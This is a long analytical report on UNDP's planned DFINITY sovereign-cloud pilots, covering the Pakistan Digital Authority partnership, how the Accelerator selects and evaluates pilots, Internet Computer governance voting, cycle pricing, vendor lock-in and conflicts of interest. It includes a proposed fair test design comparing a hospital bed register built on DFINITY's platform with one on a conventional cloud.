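Pakistan is the most important precedent because, according to Sabin, the new pilots build on DFINITY's work there. It is also the only one of the three countries where a national authority has agreed to adopt the cloud itself. That authority, the Pakistan Digital Authority, has existed since 2025. According to the OECD's *Pakistan Digital Authority (PDA)* (2026), it leads Pakistan's digital transformation, drafts the national plan for it and oversees standards for data and AI. It has more power to get ministries to use a particular system than a science ministry with a letter of intent does.

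The authority and DFINITY signed a memorandum of understanding in Islamabad on 10 February 2026. DFINITY Foundation's *Pakistan Digital Authority and DFINITY Partner for Sovereign Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) lists these plans:

- a national subnet for government software and AI-powered systems
- a messenger application for "private, verifiable communications"
- 1,500 licences for Caffeine
- training for people in government, education and business
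- a local presence for DFINITY in Pakistan.

The parties gave no price, deadline or number of nodes, and did not say who would hold the messenger's keys. If the state held them, it could read the messages, though foreign companies could not.

The press coverage adds little to the release and does not independently confirm the two parties' claims. *PDA, DFINITY partner for Sovereign Cloud infrastructure, AI Software Systems*, from Pakistan's state news agency APP, repeats the release almost word for word. Arab News' *Pakistan digital authority partners with Swiss-based group on sovereign cloud, AI systems* also relies on the official statement.

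Williams told Tech.eu that the opportunity came about because DFINITY's chief development officer, who is based in the Middle East, had relationships in Pakistan. Many contracts start this way, but other governments shouldn't assume that Pakistan chose DFINITY by comparing it with its competitors unless the authority publishes such a comparison.

### Pakistan: what is running

In July 2026 Tech.eu reported that Pakistan was "now building" its subnet. The same article, which relies heavily on Williams, also calls Pakistan the first country to "deploy" such a platform on a national scale, but it is safer to assume that the subnet was still under construction. Neither party appears to have announced since then that the subnet is running, and there is no news of the messenger either.

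A month later, the authority's chair, Sohail Munir, told Sabin in a statement that Pakistan already had several live applications that used DFINITY's tools. He didn't name them or say how many people used them. His authority signed the agreement, so he has an interest in its success, but he is also in a good position to know which applications are live.

His statement could be true even if the national subnet did not exist. An official with one of the 1,500 Caffeine licences could spend an afternoon making a form for booking meeting rooms and publish it on an ordinary subnet with nodes abroad. The form would be a live application that used DFINITY's tools, but other governments would learn almost nothing from it about whether a country can run its tax system or hospital records on machines it controls.

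DFINITY's figures for Caffeine have a similar problem. According to the February release, users worldwide entered 3.4 million "build prompts" in the three months after its launch. A user who asks for a button and then asks for it in blue has entered two prompts. The total shows that people were trying the service, but it doesn't measure how many applications they finished or still used a month later.

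Pakistan has another domestic option in Sky47 Karakoram One, the country's largest data centre and AI cloud, which Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif opened on 24 July 2026. Government institutions are to connect to it, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan inaugurates largest domestic AI data facility* (2026). Sky47 could work with DFINITY by housing some of the national subnet's nodes. But if ministries put their main systems on Sky47's ordinary cloud, Pakistan could rely much less on foreign providers with little contribution from DFINITY. How much credit DFINITY deserves for any "sovereign cloud" success in Pakistan would therefore depend on whether ministries use the subnet or Sky47's ordinary cloud.

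### What other governments can learn from this record

DFINITY and its partners publish many figures, and the Pakistan release alone includes counts of research papers, citations, patents and prompts. If a government application had a hundred thousand users, they would probably mention it, so their silence is some evidence that usage is still low. This evidence is stronger for Cambodia, where the partnership is more than two years old, than for Pakistan, where Munir made his statement six months after the signing, because government computer projects often take more than six months just to choose a supplier.

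Cambodia's slow progress is also a poor guide to how long some of the new pilots will take. A credential needs data from perhaps a dozen institutions and is useless until lenders trust it, whereas a register of available hospital beds needs only one ministry and its hospitals, and Caffeine might produce a usable draft in a day. Pilots that depend on several agencies sharing data are likely to face delays more like Cambodia's, whichever cloud they use.

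None of these projects has produced a public comparison with an ordinary cloud contract, so governments can't use them to find out what a subnet costs over several years, how many staff it takes to maintain, or whether it stays up when a provider drops out. The five countries would therefore be testing the technology for public services more or less from the beginning, even though Pakistan has gone first. This thin record doesn't prove that DFINITY is a worse choice than the hyperscalers, which presumably have also signed memoranda that came to nothing.

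UNDP could improve the evidence without waiting for the new pilots. As DFINITY's partner in Cambodia, it should know whether DFINITY finished the prototype, whether any bank tried it, and why the platform still wasn't in operation in December 2025. UNDP could publish what it knows, and the Pakistan Digital Authority could publish a list of its live applications, with the subnet that hosts each one and its number of monthly users. Both documents would take a few pages, and the five governments would have good reason to ask for them before committing staff.

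## How are the pilots chosen, run and judged?

How much the five countries learn from their pilots depends on which problems UNDP accepts, how long the teams have, and what UNDP measures at the end. UNDP has published a timetable and rules for selecting problems, because the Accelerator already has both. Pasicko's interview with Sabin is the only public source on how UNDP will judge the results.

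### From a problem to a technology partner

The Accelerator is named after the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's development targets for 2030. It starts with a problem that a UN team faces. Suppose a UNDP country office already runs a hospital programme with the health ministry, and doctors there lose hours every night phoning around for intensive-care beds. According to UNDP's programme page, *SDG Blockchain Accelerator*, the office can submit the problem without knowing which technology might solve it. Only UN bodies can submit problems, so the ministry has to go through one.

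AltFinLab then looks at how ready the programme is, how committed the team is, whether senior managers support it and whether the project could realistically go into use. The problem also has to fit at least one of four areas: digital payments, digital identity, supply chains, or data and privacy. A register of hospital beds fits none of these well, though the office could probably enter both it and the medical scans under data and privacy.

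Technology companies go through a separate assessment. AltFinLab looks for companies that have a mature product or a ready-to-use prototype, have experience relevant to the region, and can work with public bodies. It finds them through its partners, so a company that uses DFINITY's network, rather than DFINITY itself, may build the bed register.

AltFinLab chose the previous group of teams differently. In 2025 it matched 50 UN teams with companies and gave them an 11-day online hackathon to write a plan. The teams then presented at a "Demo Day", and 37 went through, as UNDP's *37 Teams Selected to Join Cohort 2 of the SDG Blockchain Accelerator* (2025) describes. That method rewards a good presentation. The current one puts more weight on whether an existing programme could use the result, which seems a better predictor of whether the result will be used.

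Besides DFINITY, FLock.io also has something to offer on the 2026 edition's "decentralized AI & cloud" track. The London company, which works on federated learning, joined the Accelerator in August 2025, according to UNDP's *United Nations Development Programme Announces Stellar and FLock.io as New Partners* (2025). With federated learning, three hospitals that may not share their X-rays can still train a model together to recognise tuberculosis. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a coordinator, which averages them and returns an improved model. The X-rays never leave the hospitals, although the parameter changes can sometimes reveal something about them. FLock.io said in a press release, *With UNDP, FLock's SDG Blockchain Accelerator applies decentralized AI to uplift communities* (2025), that it was co-leading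 seven projects in the second cohort.

The Swiss Partisia Foundation offers multiparty computation, a way for several computers to calculate with data that none of them can read. Suppose the three hospitals want to know how many tuberculosis cases they have in total without revealing their own numbers. A hospital with 12 cases splits this into three random parts, say 50, −61 and 23, and sends one part to each of three computers. The other two hospitals do the same with their 7 and 20 cases. Each computer adds up the parts it has received, and the three sums add up to 39, the correct total. A hospital's number can be worked out only by combining its parts from all three computers.

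Both methods could be useful to the pilots while cloud engines lack protected hardware. Partisia's technology might suit statistics on sensitive data better than DFINITY's. It would work poorly for reading 200,000 scans, because multiparty computation becomes very slow for calculations as large as an image model.

UNDP's *SDG Blockchain Accelerator* (2026), a review of the first two cohorts, calls UNDP's approach "neutral" because it works with several technologies and can match each problem to the most suitable one. In the DFINITY pilots, by contrast, Pasicko told Sabin that each country would turn a need into a project to build and test with DFINITY's technology. If UNDP chose the supplier before seeing the problems, it will naturally pick problems that suit the supplier, and good results will show only that DFINITY's technology suits some problems.

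This makes it harder for UNDP to find out where decentralized cloud doesn't make sense, which is one of the things it wants to learn. It could recover some of that information with little effort by publishing a list of the problems it considered for DFINITY's technology and turned down, with a sentence on each.

### Two timetables

The five pilots and the Accelerator's third cohort have different descriptions and, as far as anyone can tell, different dates.

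| | Five pilots, according to Sabin | Third cohort of the Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the problem | Participating governments | UN teams |
| Selection | Within about a month of 25 August 2026 | Applications until 30 September 2026 |
| Building the solution | No dates | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| Preparing for deployment | No dates | February to May 2027 |
| Afterwards | UNDP evaluates the pilots | Continued support from June 2027 |

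Pasicko's estimate of "about a month" from 25 August ended a few days before the Accelerator's deadline. UNDP may have picked the five countries from early applications or approached governments separately, or the estimate may have been rough. The pilots and the third cohort may therefore overlap without being the same. A country could have a DFINITY pilot outside the Accelerator, and a team on the "decentralized AI & cloud" track could work with FLock.io without using DFINITY's network.

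As of 5 December 2026, there is no public list of the five countries, and the Accelerator's page doesn't name the teams in the third cohort. On 20 October, EconoTimes' *UNDP Signs Two-Year Deal for Cybersecurity Training in Public Institutions* described the Accelerator as "now preparing for a third cohort", although the building stage was due to start that month. In 2025 UNDP announced its 37 teams five weeks after the hackathon ended, but more than nine weeks have passed since this year's deadline.

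Delays this long are ordinary for anything that needs a government's signature, and UNDP may have chosen the countries without announcing them. But the building stage lasts only four months. A team that starts in December and still has to finish in February will probably drop the parts that don't produce a working demonstration, such as security tests and measurements of how things worked before the pilot.

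### What the first two cohorts produced

UNDP reports these totals for the two earlier cohorts. The shares are calculated from them.

| Stage | Number | Share of problems submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Problems submitted by UN teams | 304 | 100% |
| Teams that took part | 50 | 16% |
| "Implementation-ready" solutions | 46 | 15% |
| Solutions inside existing programmes (70% of the 46) | about 32 | 11% |
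| Solutions in testing, piloting or roll-out | 12 | 4% |

AltFinLab is selective about which teams it admits, but 46 of the 50 it admitted (92%) finished with a solution it calls ready, so that standard doesn't separate good projects from weak ones very well. The 70% figure also partly reflects the entry rules, because the Accelerator looks for problems from existing programmes. For the third cohort, UNDP wants every solution to belong to a programme with at least a year left to run, which could raise the figure to 100% without any solution working better.

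UNDP describes the 12 in three ways. In April 2026 it wrote that they were "already entering real-world testing". In the August call for applications, UNDP (2026) wrote that they had "progressed into piloting". On the Accelerator's page, UNDP describes them as "already rolling out in country contexts". The difference would matter to a ministry, because testing might involve one clinic for a month, whereas a roll-out suggests that somebody has already decided the technology works. Since the number is 12 each time, the safest reading is that they are still at the testing stage.

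In October 2025, UNDP expected the 37 teams in the second cohort to have solutions "tested and deployed in real-world settings" by the end of the programme. By April, 12 of the 46 teams across the two cohorts had solutions in or entering testing, fewer than UNDP had hoped. In the same review, UNDP wrote that the main constraint was "no longer whether these solutions work", although the other 34 teams' solutions had not been tested and nobody could yet know whether they worked.

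These totals don't show how many people use a solution or how much it helps them. EMURGO Labs, an Accelerator partner that develops products for the Cardano blockchain, has published user figures for 14 of the projects. Its *SDG Blockchain Accelerator* (2026) reports 1,940 direct users, about 140 per project, and 7,623 beneficiaries, based on the teams' own submissions. It forecasts 2.36 million beneficiaries if the projects spread, about 310 times the current number.

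The review's account of the projects' progress calls for some caution. It lists four projects as live, but one of them, a plastic-recovery platform in El Salvador that reuses software from Armenia, did not yet have a finished memorandum with the government. Another, in Bangladesh, had between 20 and 50 producers in its pilot. The review's headline figure is seven projects that are live or ready for a pilot, but its own list contains six.

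Even an accurate count of users would not measure benefit. A waste collector whose deliveries are now recorded on a blockchain may earn the same as before. One project does have an obvious measure of benefit, which is how long small firms wait for loan guarantee payments under a government scheme. UNDP says they wait up to six months and that the pilot is automating the process. Comparing the median wait before and after would show whether the pilot helped, but UNDP hasn't published those figures.

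The Accelerator has clearer results as training. For 82% of the country offices that took part, it was their first direct experience with blockchain or similar technology, and the share reporting a high or very high understanding rose from 21% to 60%. Staff rated their own understanding, but an office that understands the technology is probably harder to mislead, which helps a government that relies on the office for advice.

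AltFinLab can also run more demanding tests than the totals suggest. Three teams from the second cohort tested blockchain payments in Haiti, Guatemala and The Gambia with the foundation behind the Stellar network. According to UNDP's *Digital payments that work under real constraints*, they were testing whether payments would work with patchy connections and where people mostly use cash. A bed register needs the same kind of test, in a hospital where the internet fails twice a week.

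### Cost, ease of use and officials' opinions

According to Sabin, UNDP plans to judge the DFINITY pilots on factors including cost, ease of use and whether the participating officials think the technology is worth scaling. UNDP has not published a full list of criteria, so there may be others. These three are sensible, but each could easily give misleading results.

The reported cost of a pilot depends on whether UNDP counts staff time. At $300 a month, which fits Williams's estimate for most organisations, hosting would cost $18,000 over five years. If the ministry also needs half of one engineer's time, at $10,000 a year for that half, staffing would add $50,000, and even free hosting would save only about a quarter of the total. If DFINITY lends its own engineers during the pilot, the accounts will leave out this larger cost, which the ministry will have to pay once they leave.

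Ease of use depends on who is using the system and for what. An official may like being able to describe a form to Caffeine and see it appear a few minutes later. The nurse will care about how many taps it takes to reserve a bed during a night shift. The administrator will care most about restoring the register after a bad update. There may be no bad update during a four-month pilot, so UNDP could run a test in which she restores the register without DFINITY's help, and time her.

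The officials' opinion is useful because they know things that outsiders don't, such as whether the ministry will pay for the system next year. But they will have proposed the problem, defended the project to their superiors and spent months on it, and few people in that position would tell a UN agency that it was a mistake. UNDP would get a more critical assessment by asking the nurses, or the officials who would have to pay.

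The three criteria don't include a comparison with an ordinary cloud. An official could truthfully report that the bed register is cheap, easy and worth expanding even if the same register on a rented server would have been cheaper and just as easy. The criteria also omit security, a gap that UNDP's new cybersecurity agreement with the Blockchain for Good Alliance only partly fills. The alliance, which the crypto exchange Bybit founded, will provide specialists for training and advice over two years, some of it through the Accelerator. EconoTimes reported no date for the first session, and training officials doesn't test the register's security the way hiring someone to try to break into it would.

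The criteria also don't cover what happens when a ministry leaves the platform, or what changes for the public, such as how long patients wait for a hospital bed.

### A fair comparison for one pilot

UNDP could fill these gaps for one pilot without turning it into a research institute's project. The bed register is a good candidate because it is small.

UNDP would write one specification and have two teams build it. The first would use Caffeine and a cloud engine with seven nodes, five at domestic providers and two at American ones. The second would use an ordinary American cloud contract, with a standby copy in the ministry's own building. The second team should also have an AI coding tool. Otherwise the first might finish sooner only because AI speeds up programming, a benefit the ministry could get with any host. Both teams would get the same number of hours, and UNDP would count every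 service at its list price, including anything a supplier gives away.

To compare reliability, the testers should cause failures themselves, using invented patient records, rather than wait for failures to happen. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, or just under three hours in a four-month pilot, so a single afternoon's outage would decide the result.

| Test | What the testers do | Which version should do better |
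|---|---|---|
| Foreign cut-off | Disconnect every American machine without warning | The cloud engine, unless the standby takes over smoothly |
| Tampering | Log in as the operator of one machine and give away an occupied bed | The cloud engine, because the other nodes reject the change |
| Secrecy | Log in as the operator of one machine and try to read the records | The ordinary cloud if it uses confidential computing, until DFINITY offers protected engines |
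| Break-in | Let outside specialists attack both registers for two weeks | Unclear, since it depends more on the code than on the host |
| Leaving | Ask a new team to move the register elsewhere within a month | Probably the ordinary cloud, if it uses a common database |
| Five-year cost | Add up hosting, staff, training and the cost of leaving | Unclear |

UNDP should write down what counts as a good result before the pilot starts, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a result, such as forty minutes of downtime, was acceptable. Someone other than AltFinLab and DFINITY should run the tests, since both want the pilot to succeed.

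Whether patients benefit from the register is a separate question that hardly depends on the host. If the country had eight health regions, UNDP could randomly choose four to get the register at once while the other four kept telephoning for three months. It would compare the average time between a doctor's request and a confirmed bed. If the register made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 70 chance that all four regions with it had shorter average times than all four without it. With so few regions, UNDP would miss a small improvement, but a register that can't produce a large one may not be worth the trouble.

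If the wait fell from forty minutes to ten, the ministry should keep the register and could use the results in the table to decide where to host it. Without the comparison, the people running a pilot on DFINITY's network would probably report the thirty minutes saved as a success for sovereign cloud.

Only one of the five countries would need to do this. Requiring it of all five would be a serious problem, because it doubles the work for a small team with four months. The second version should also take fairly little effort to build if AI tools have made software as easy to produce as Williams says.

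### Before a pilot becomes a public service

A match in the Accelerator is not a contract. UNDP tells its teams that they control the relationship and may drop the matched company or look at other options later. It also warns them that funding isn't guaranteed. A team whose register works well in February 2027 would spend the following months looking for money and a way to buy the service.

UNDP knows that moving from a pilot to a public service is slow. Project Catalyst's *Advancing UNDP–Cardano Through Institutional Integration* is a request to Cardano's funding programme for 700,000 ADA, the network's token, to support the third and fourth cohorts. The request, which names UNDP as the lead organisation, says that most of the UN's blockchain projects stall at the proof-of-concept stage, and that procurement, compliance and getting everyone to agree take longer than developing the technology.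 A pilot that finishes on time in May could easily need another year before any public service depends on it.

The procurement rules depend on who pays. If a UNDP office buys the service, UNDP's financial regulations require it to consider value for money, fairness and transparency, international competition, and UNDP's own interests. The office would normally have to let DFINITY's competitors bid, or explain why it didn't. If the ministry buys the service with its own money, national procurement law applies, which may be stricter or much looser.

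A pilot can also weaken competition before anyone advertises a contract. A team that has spent months working with canisters may write a tender that requires them, which would limit bidding to companies that use DFINITY's technology. The team would do better to require a register that keeps running when any one foreign country withdraws its machines, which DFINITY and several of its competitors could provide.

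UNDP's work on digital payments shows roughly what it does between a pilot and regular use. By July 2026 it had done research in 17 countries and run live pilots in five with the Stellar Development Foundation, according to UNDP (2026). Biometric Update's *UNDP moves to scale blockchain based digital payments after successful pilots* reports that the next phase, which runs until 2027, is to set up the governance, onboarding and safeguards that country offices need to use such payments responsibly. If UNDP treats sovereign cloud the same way, five successful pilots would lead to another year or so of preparation.

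The UN has separate safeguards for digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that many public services build on. Its Universal DPI Safeguards Framework contains 18 principles and roughly 300 practices, according to Biometric Update's *Applications open for DPI Safeguards Accelerator as UN signals urgency*. The article describes a push to turn these from optional guidelines into structural requirements, so governments can presumably still ignore them. A national subnet that hosts the identity system would almost certainly count as DPI, though a single bed register might not.

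The measures the article mentions would still be useful, even for the register. A risk assessment would establish what happens to patients if the register fails or leaks data. A complaints process would let a family challenge a record that wrongly shows their father as discharged, and make clear who has to correct it. Offline access matters because a hospital with a broken connection can't reach any node, however many are running. Its doctors need a telephone number and a paper procedure. A rural clinic without a computer also needs a way to request a bed, or the register will mainly help the hospitals that were already best connected.

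UNDP and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run a DPI Safeguards Accelerator that offers grants of up to $70,000 for this kind of work. UNDP reports that Robert Opp, who spoke for it when it announced the DFINITY partnership, also took part in the accelerator's launch, so the people running the two programmes should be able to make contact easily. But applications for the first round closed on 30 July, almost four weeks before UNDP announced the DFINITY pilots. Any of the five countries that had not already applied will have to wait for a second round or find money for its safeguards elsewhere.

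## Would governments come to depend on DFINITY instead?

If the health ministry moves its register of beds from Amazon to a cloud engine, Amazon can no longer raise the ministry's price or close its account. But the register then runs on a single protocol, which one foundation largely develops. People who hold the protocol's token vote on its rules, and the token pays for parts of the service. A critic could say the ministry has only exchanged its dependence on Amazon for dependence on a much smaller and less proven supplier.

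DFINITY replies that nobody owns the Internet Computer. According to Internet Computer, the network runs without "a foundation in the loop". Its code is public, and an engine's owner can change hosts. This reply is convincing about hosts, but less so about voting, prices and the programming language.

### Who can change an engine's software?

To vote in the Network Nervous System (NNS), holders of ICP lock their tokens in accounts called neurons. They decide on new software, on subnets and on which companies may run nodes. Internet Computer's *Governance* explains how the network counts votes:

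voting power = tokens locked × bonus for the waiting period × bonus for age

The waiting period for getting tokens back ranges from two weeks to two years. Its bonus multiplies a holder's votes by up to 3 at two years, and the age bonus multiplies them by up to 1.25 after four years, so 100 tokens can count for up to 375 votes. The idea is that people who can't sell quickly will vote for the network's long-term good.

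Few holders have time to study every proposal, so they can set their neuron to follow up to 15 others on a topic. It votes yes once more than half of those have voted yes. A proposal passes immediately if more than half of all voting power supports it. Otherwise voting stays open for four to eight days, and the proposal needs a majority of the votes cast and support from at least 3% of all voting power. The network then carries out the decision automatically.

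These votes can also affect private engines. The network's registry can change a subnet's settings and install new software on all its nodes. In 2026 Pietro di Marco of DFINITY proposed letting the engine controller, the program that manages cloud engines, make both kinds of change to engines. The NNS kept the same powers, and di Marco wrote in *Upgrade the Registry Canister to Commit 8facd56* that it "may still target subnets of any type". He did not mention any requirement for the engine owner's consent.

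The voters could therefore stop an engine by installing software that refuses to run. They can also rewrite the engine controller, the subject of di Marco's *Upgrade the Engine-controller Canister to Commit 8facd56*, and, according to documentation on Mintlify, freeze "malicious canister software". Williams warned Sabin about kill switches, but his own network has something close to one, though using it requires a public vote.

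Somebody needs the power to update the network, because otherwise it would soon be full of known security holes. The danger depends on who can win a vote. According to *DFINITY Foundation’s approach to voting on Governance proposals*, an older forum post, the foundation's 54 million locked tokens gave it 22% of all voting power. With that share, it would win any vote in which less than 44% of voting power took part. Its share has probably changed since, because the network shortened the waiting periods in 2026 and now takes votes away from inactive neurons.

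DFINITY directs far more votes than it owns because many holders follow it. By one outside estimate, DFINITY and its followers accounted for 97% of the vote on deploying node software and 82% on administering nodes. If those shares are still roughly right, DFINITY can normally decide such a proposal by itself, perhaps long before the four days are over.

DFINITY's public neuron follows key members of the foundation's team, and DFINITY destroyed the neuron's private key when it created the neuron. DFINITY argues that this keeps the voting power decentralized. Destroying the key does prevent a thief from stealing it and casting the votes, but the votes still follow a group of colleagues at one foundation, and a government with power over those colleagues could try to tell them how to vote.

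Holders can follow someone other than DFINITY. *NNS Updates 2025-06-13* (2025) describes one alternative, CodeGov, whose developers review technical proposals and vote independently of the foundation. If enough holders switched to CodeGov, DFINITY would lose its voting majority.

Voting power is often concentrated in systems of this kind. *The Economics of Blockchain Governance* (Liu and Zhang, 2024) cites research that found this in 21 systems on the Ethereum network, and other work on the risk of systematic bribery. The paper's own simulation of 10,000 token holders suggests that the NNS's rewards lead more people to lock up tokens, but it doesn't show who holds the votes in the actual NNS.

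Spreading the votes more evenly would also carry a risk, because DFINITY's large bloc makes it harder for a hostile state to take over by buying ICP. MEXC reported in early 2026 that ICP traded at $2.52 and had a market value of $1.38 billion. A state could afford a large stake, although its own buying would push up the price.

A public vote on published code is an improvement on Amazon, which can change the software on its machines without asking anyone outside the company. Di Marco's proposals include the commands for rebuilding the software and checking its fingerprint. But a ministry that loses Amazon's service knows whom to sue, as Nayara did when Microsoft cut it off. Most of the NNS's voters have no contract with the ministry, which may not know who they are. The ministry could ask DFINITY to promise in writing to vote against any change to the ministry's engine that it hasn't approved.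 DFINITY would still have to obey Swiss courts, and the voters who follow it could vote differently.

### What the ministry would pay

Customers pay for computing and storage on the public network in cycles. One trillion cycles cost one XDR, an International Monetary Fund unit based on several major currencies and worth roughly $1.40. Customers buy ICP tokens, which the network burns (destroys) and replaces with cycles at the current rate.

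Suppose the ministry's bill is 100 trillion cycles, or 100 XDR. If one ICP is worth 2 XDR, the ministry needs 50 tokens. If the price halves, the ministry needs 100 tokens, which still cost 100 XDR. According to VentureBeat, ICP fell from a peak of around $700 after its launch in 2021 to below $3 in 2023. A ministry that buys tokens only when it needs cycles would hardly be affected by such a fall, but one that kept its annual budget in ICP could lose most of it.

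This mechanism stabilises the price of a cycle, but the network can still charge more cycles for the same work. Storage inside canisters cost about $5 per gigabyte per year on a 13-node subnet, and Williams and Assmann (2026) suggest charging five to ten times as much in *Mission 70 and Accelerating the Internet Computer Economy*. Storing the 4 TB of X-rays from the earlier example would then cost between $100,000 and $200,000 a year instead of about $20,000. They also expect a cheaper service for files that rarely change, which would store the X-rays for about $2,400 a year at its target price.

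Williams and Assmann want higher prices partly because these burn more ICP, which tends to benefit its holders, who also vote on the network's economic rules. In *Evaluating Compute Pricing in Response to Increased Demand*, a discussion of an earlier price change, one participant wrote that growing use at the right prices was "good news for ICP token holders". Amazon's shareholders also like high prices, but a large customer can negotiate a fixed price with Amazon.

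Prices may have to rise anyway. In February 2026 customers were burning 0.05 XDR a second, or about $2 million a year. Meanwhile the network was issuing new tokens to its node providers at 3.84% of the supply per year, worth around $50 million at the market value MEXC reported. Customers therefore covered about 4% of these rewards, and token holders paid for the rest through inflation. Usage can recover, since customers burned more than fifteen times as much for several months in 2025, but a ministry can't count on today's prices lasting ten years.

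Owners of cloud engines avoid most of this. According to DFINITY's *Cloud Engine Canisters*, a guide for developers, software on an engine uses no cycles for computing, storage or ordinary web requests. The owner pays for the nodes instead. Under Williams and Assmann's plan, node providers keep 80% of this revenue, and the network uses the other 20% to buy and burn ICP. Williams told The Enterprise AI Show that the owner needn't handle tokens, because payment happens behind the scenes.

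His estimate in Tech.eu of "a few hundred dollars a month" is believable for an engine of four small virtual machines but looks low for full-sized servers. Williams and Assmann estimate that each of the network's older servers costs $300 to $800 a month to run, excluding the hardware, which the providers have already paid off. The next table shows what engines of such servers would cost, and what providers would have to charge to break even after the network's 20% share.

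| Engine | Monthly cost of running the servers | Monthly price needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | $1,200–3,200 | $1,500–4,000 |
| 7 nodes | $2,100–5,600 | $2,600–7,000 |
| 10 nodes | $3,000–8,000 | $3,800–10,000 |

The bed register could probably run on small machines, but the ministry would pay extra for some functions. An engine can't derive encryption keys with vetKeys by itself, so it has to request them from the public network through a proxy, a program that pays in cycles from the engine's balance. Each key costs about 0.026 XDR, or just under four cents. If the hospitals' software requested a new key at each of 1,000 logins a day, the keys would cost about $13,000 a year. AI requests also cost extra, and these figures don't include the cost of the ministry's staff.

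The proxy also creates a technical dependence. A ministry could choose seven nodes with domestic owners and still need machines abroad to unlock its encrypted records. If the engine lost its connection to the public network, it might keep running, but it couldn't derive new keys.

### Moving to an ordinary server

Williams says that governments can inspect the network's code because it is open source. Public code also offers some protection if DFINITY closes, because another organisation could maintain it. But the ministry's lawyers would first have to check whether the licences let the ministry run a separate network, and the ministry would need engineers who understand the system. Williams and Assmann write that the difficulty of reproducing the technology provides "a strong competitive moat". Keeping competitors out also leaves customers with fewer suppliers.

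Leaving also means moving the application, whose backend Caffeine writes in DFINITY's own language, Motoko. In an ordinary register, a program sends each reservation to a separate database, and programmers write code to move data between the two. In Motoko, a programmer declares a list of beds, and the list is stored as part of the program. This is simpler, and it allows a safety check that blocks updates that would accidentally delete data. VentureBeat cautions that the check has yet to be proven at scale. The check also can't stop a faulty update from marking every bed as free.

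The drawback is that there is no database to copy. A team moving the register to an ordinary server would have to:

1. add a function that exports the beds and reservations to a common format
2. set up a database on the new server and load the data into it
3. rewrite the Motoko program in another language
4. replace the login and any other functions that the network provided
5. connect the nurses' screens to the new program and run both versions until they agree.

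If the ministry encrypted its records with vetKeys, it would have to decrypt them before leaving. The keys depend on the proxy that requested them, and if an administrator deletes that proxy, nobody can derive the keys again. DFINITY warns developers that they could lose access to Bitcoin this way, and a hospital could likewise lose access to its patients' histories.

AI makes most of these steps easier. Caffeine wrote a 700-line blog in a couple of minutes, and a competing tool could presumably translate a register of similar length about as fast. Testing it and moving the records would take longer. But the same tools make it easier to leave Amazon, which weakens one of the reasons for choosing DFINITY.

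How hard it is for the ministry to leave a hyperscaler depends on which services it rents. Leaving would be harder if it built the register around a database that only Amazon offers than if it used PostgreSQL, a free database that the hyperscalers host but that also runs almost anywhere else.

| | Cloud engine with Motoko | Hyperscaler's own database and tools | Standard open-source software on any host |
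|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the host | Add new nodes, then remove the old ones; no interruption, according to Williams | Rewrite whatever uses the company's own services | Copy the data and restart elsewhere, usually with a short interruption |
| Taking out the data | The program needs an export function | Export the data and convert it | Restore an ordinary backup |
| Taking out the program | Rewrite most of it | Rewrite part of it | Little or no change |
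| Finding someone to maintain it | Difficult | Fairly easy | Easy |

A cloud engine makes it easier to change hosts but harder to change software. This suits a ministry that mainly fears a dispute with its host. A ministry that worries the whole platform may not exist in ten years would be safer with PostgreSQL, though it would have to arrange its own protection against a host that fails or cheats.

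The last row of the table may matter most in a small country. Williams estimates that about 35,000 engineers work on blockchain applications and 15 million build ordinary ones. Presumably only some of the 35,000 know Motoko. He expects AI to do this work in future, which would make the shortage matter less. Until then, the ministry could have its canisters written in Rust, a widely used language that also works on engines. If it left, it would still have to replace the parts that depend on the network, but it could keep much of the rest. A nightly export to a server in the ministry's own building would help with any of these platforms and give it a copy to work from if the engine stopped.

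### Who gains from the UN's name?

The five pilots would bring in very little money. If each government spent $300 a month on an engine, they would pay $18,000 a year in total, and the network would use $3,600 of that to buy and burn ICP. DFINITY has much more to gain from a higher ICP price. If it still holds the 54 million tokens it once reported, its holding would be worth about $136 million at the early 2026 price, and every 1% rise would add nearly $1.4 million.

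Working with the UN could help ICP's price by making the technology look more respectable. Williams has admitted that his industry's reputation is "a bit tarnished and probably rightfully so", and investors in ICP have brought class actions alleging that the project misled them. But good publicity, such as the launch of the Swiss Subnet, doesn't reliably raise the price. ICP lost 62% of its value in the three months around that launch.

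None of this means that DFINITY is acting in bad faith. Amazon also hopes that pilots will lead to sales. But a token can gain value on the day of an announcement, years before anyone knows whether a hospital benefited. UNDP could reasonably ask DFINITY to publish its current token holdings, and ask UNDP staff working on the pilots to declare theirs.

DFINITY also has a seat on UNDP's Blockchain Advisory Group. UNDP launched the group in Paris on 3 June 2026, just under twelve weeks before it announced the pilots, and UNDP Associate Administrator Haoliang Xu chairs it, according to FinDev Gateway's *UNDP Launches Blockchain Advisory Group to Explore Blockchain for Public Good* (2026). UNDP says the group is meant to turn discussion into "concrete opportunities for collaboration and action".

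UNDP says the Accelerator's current partners also belong to the group. Seven of the ten appear on the group's membership list, including DFINITY, FLock.io, Partisia and the foundations behind Cardano and Stellar. The list also includes the Exponential Science Foundation, which is UNDP's partner in the academy for governments, as well as the crypto exchange Kraken and the industry news site Cointelegraph.

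All 26 members of the group come from the blockchain industry or the organisations around it, so they seem very unlikely to tell UNDP that a ministry would be better off with a conventional database such as PostgreSQL. Asking suppliers for advice is not improper, and UNDP doesn't say that the group chooses technology for particular countries. But UNDP would get more balanced advice if it added a few people who run ordinary government databases, and perhaps an auditor who has had to close down a failed computer project.

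### Does development work need blockchains?

UNDP presents blockchain as an addition to existing systems that may widen access, improve efficiency and make records more transparent, according to Digital Watch's *UNDP launches Blockchain Advisory Group for financial inclusion*. It is exploring uses in payments, climate finance, digital identity, public procurement and other areas. The case for blockchain is strongest when several organisations need to share one record but none would accept another keeping it. If three foreign donors, a ministry and a dozen local charities all give cash to flood victims, a shared record could show who has already received money without letting any one organisation rewrite it.

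The case is weaker when everyone involved already has to trust a ministry or a bank, because an ordinary database is usually cheaper, faster and easier to repair.

A ministry can also get some of the protection without a blockchain. Every evening, it could calculate a fingerprint of the day's payments and send it to the auditor, the donors and a newspaper. If an official later changed a payment from $50 to $500, the records would no longer match the fingerprint. This would detect tampering but not prevent it, and it wouldn't keep the service running if a host withdrew. Detection might be enough for cash payments that auditors check once a month, but it would come too late for a record of the last free intensive-care bed, although few people would have a reason to falsify that record.

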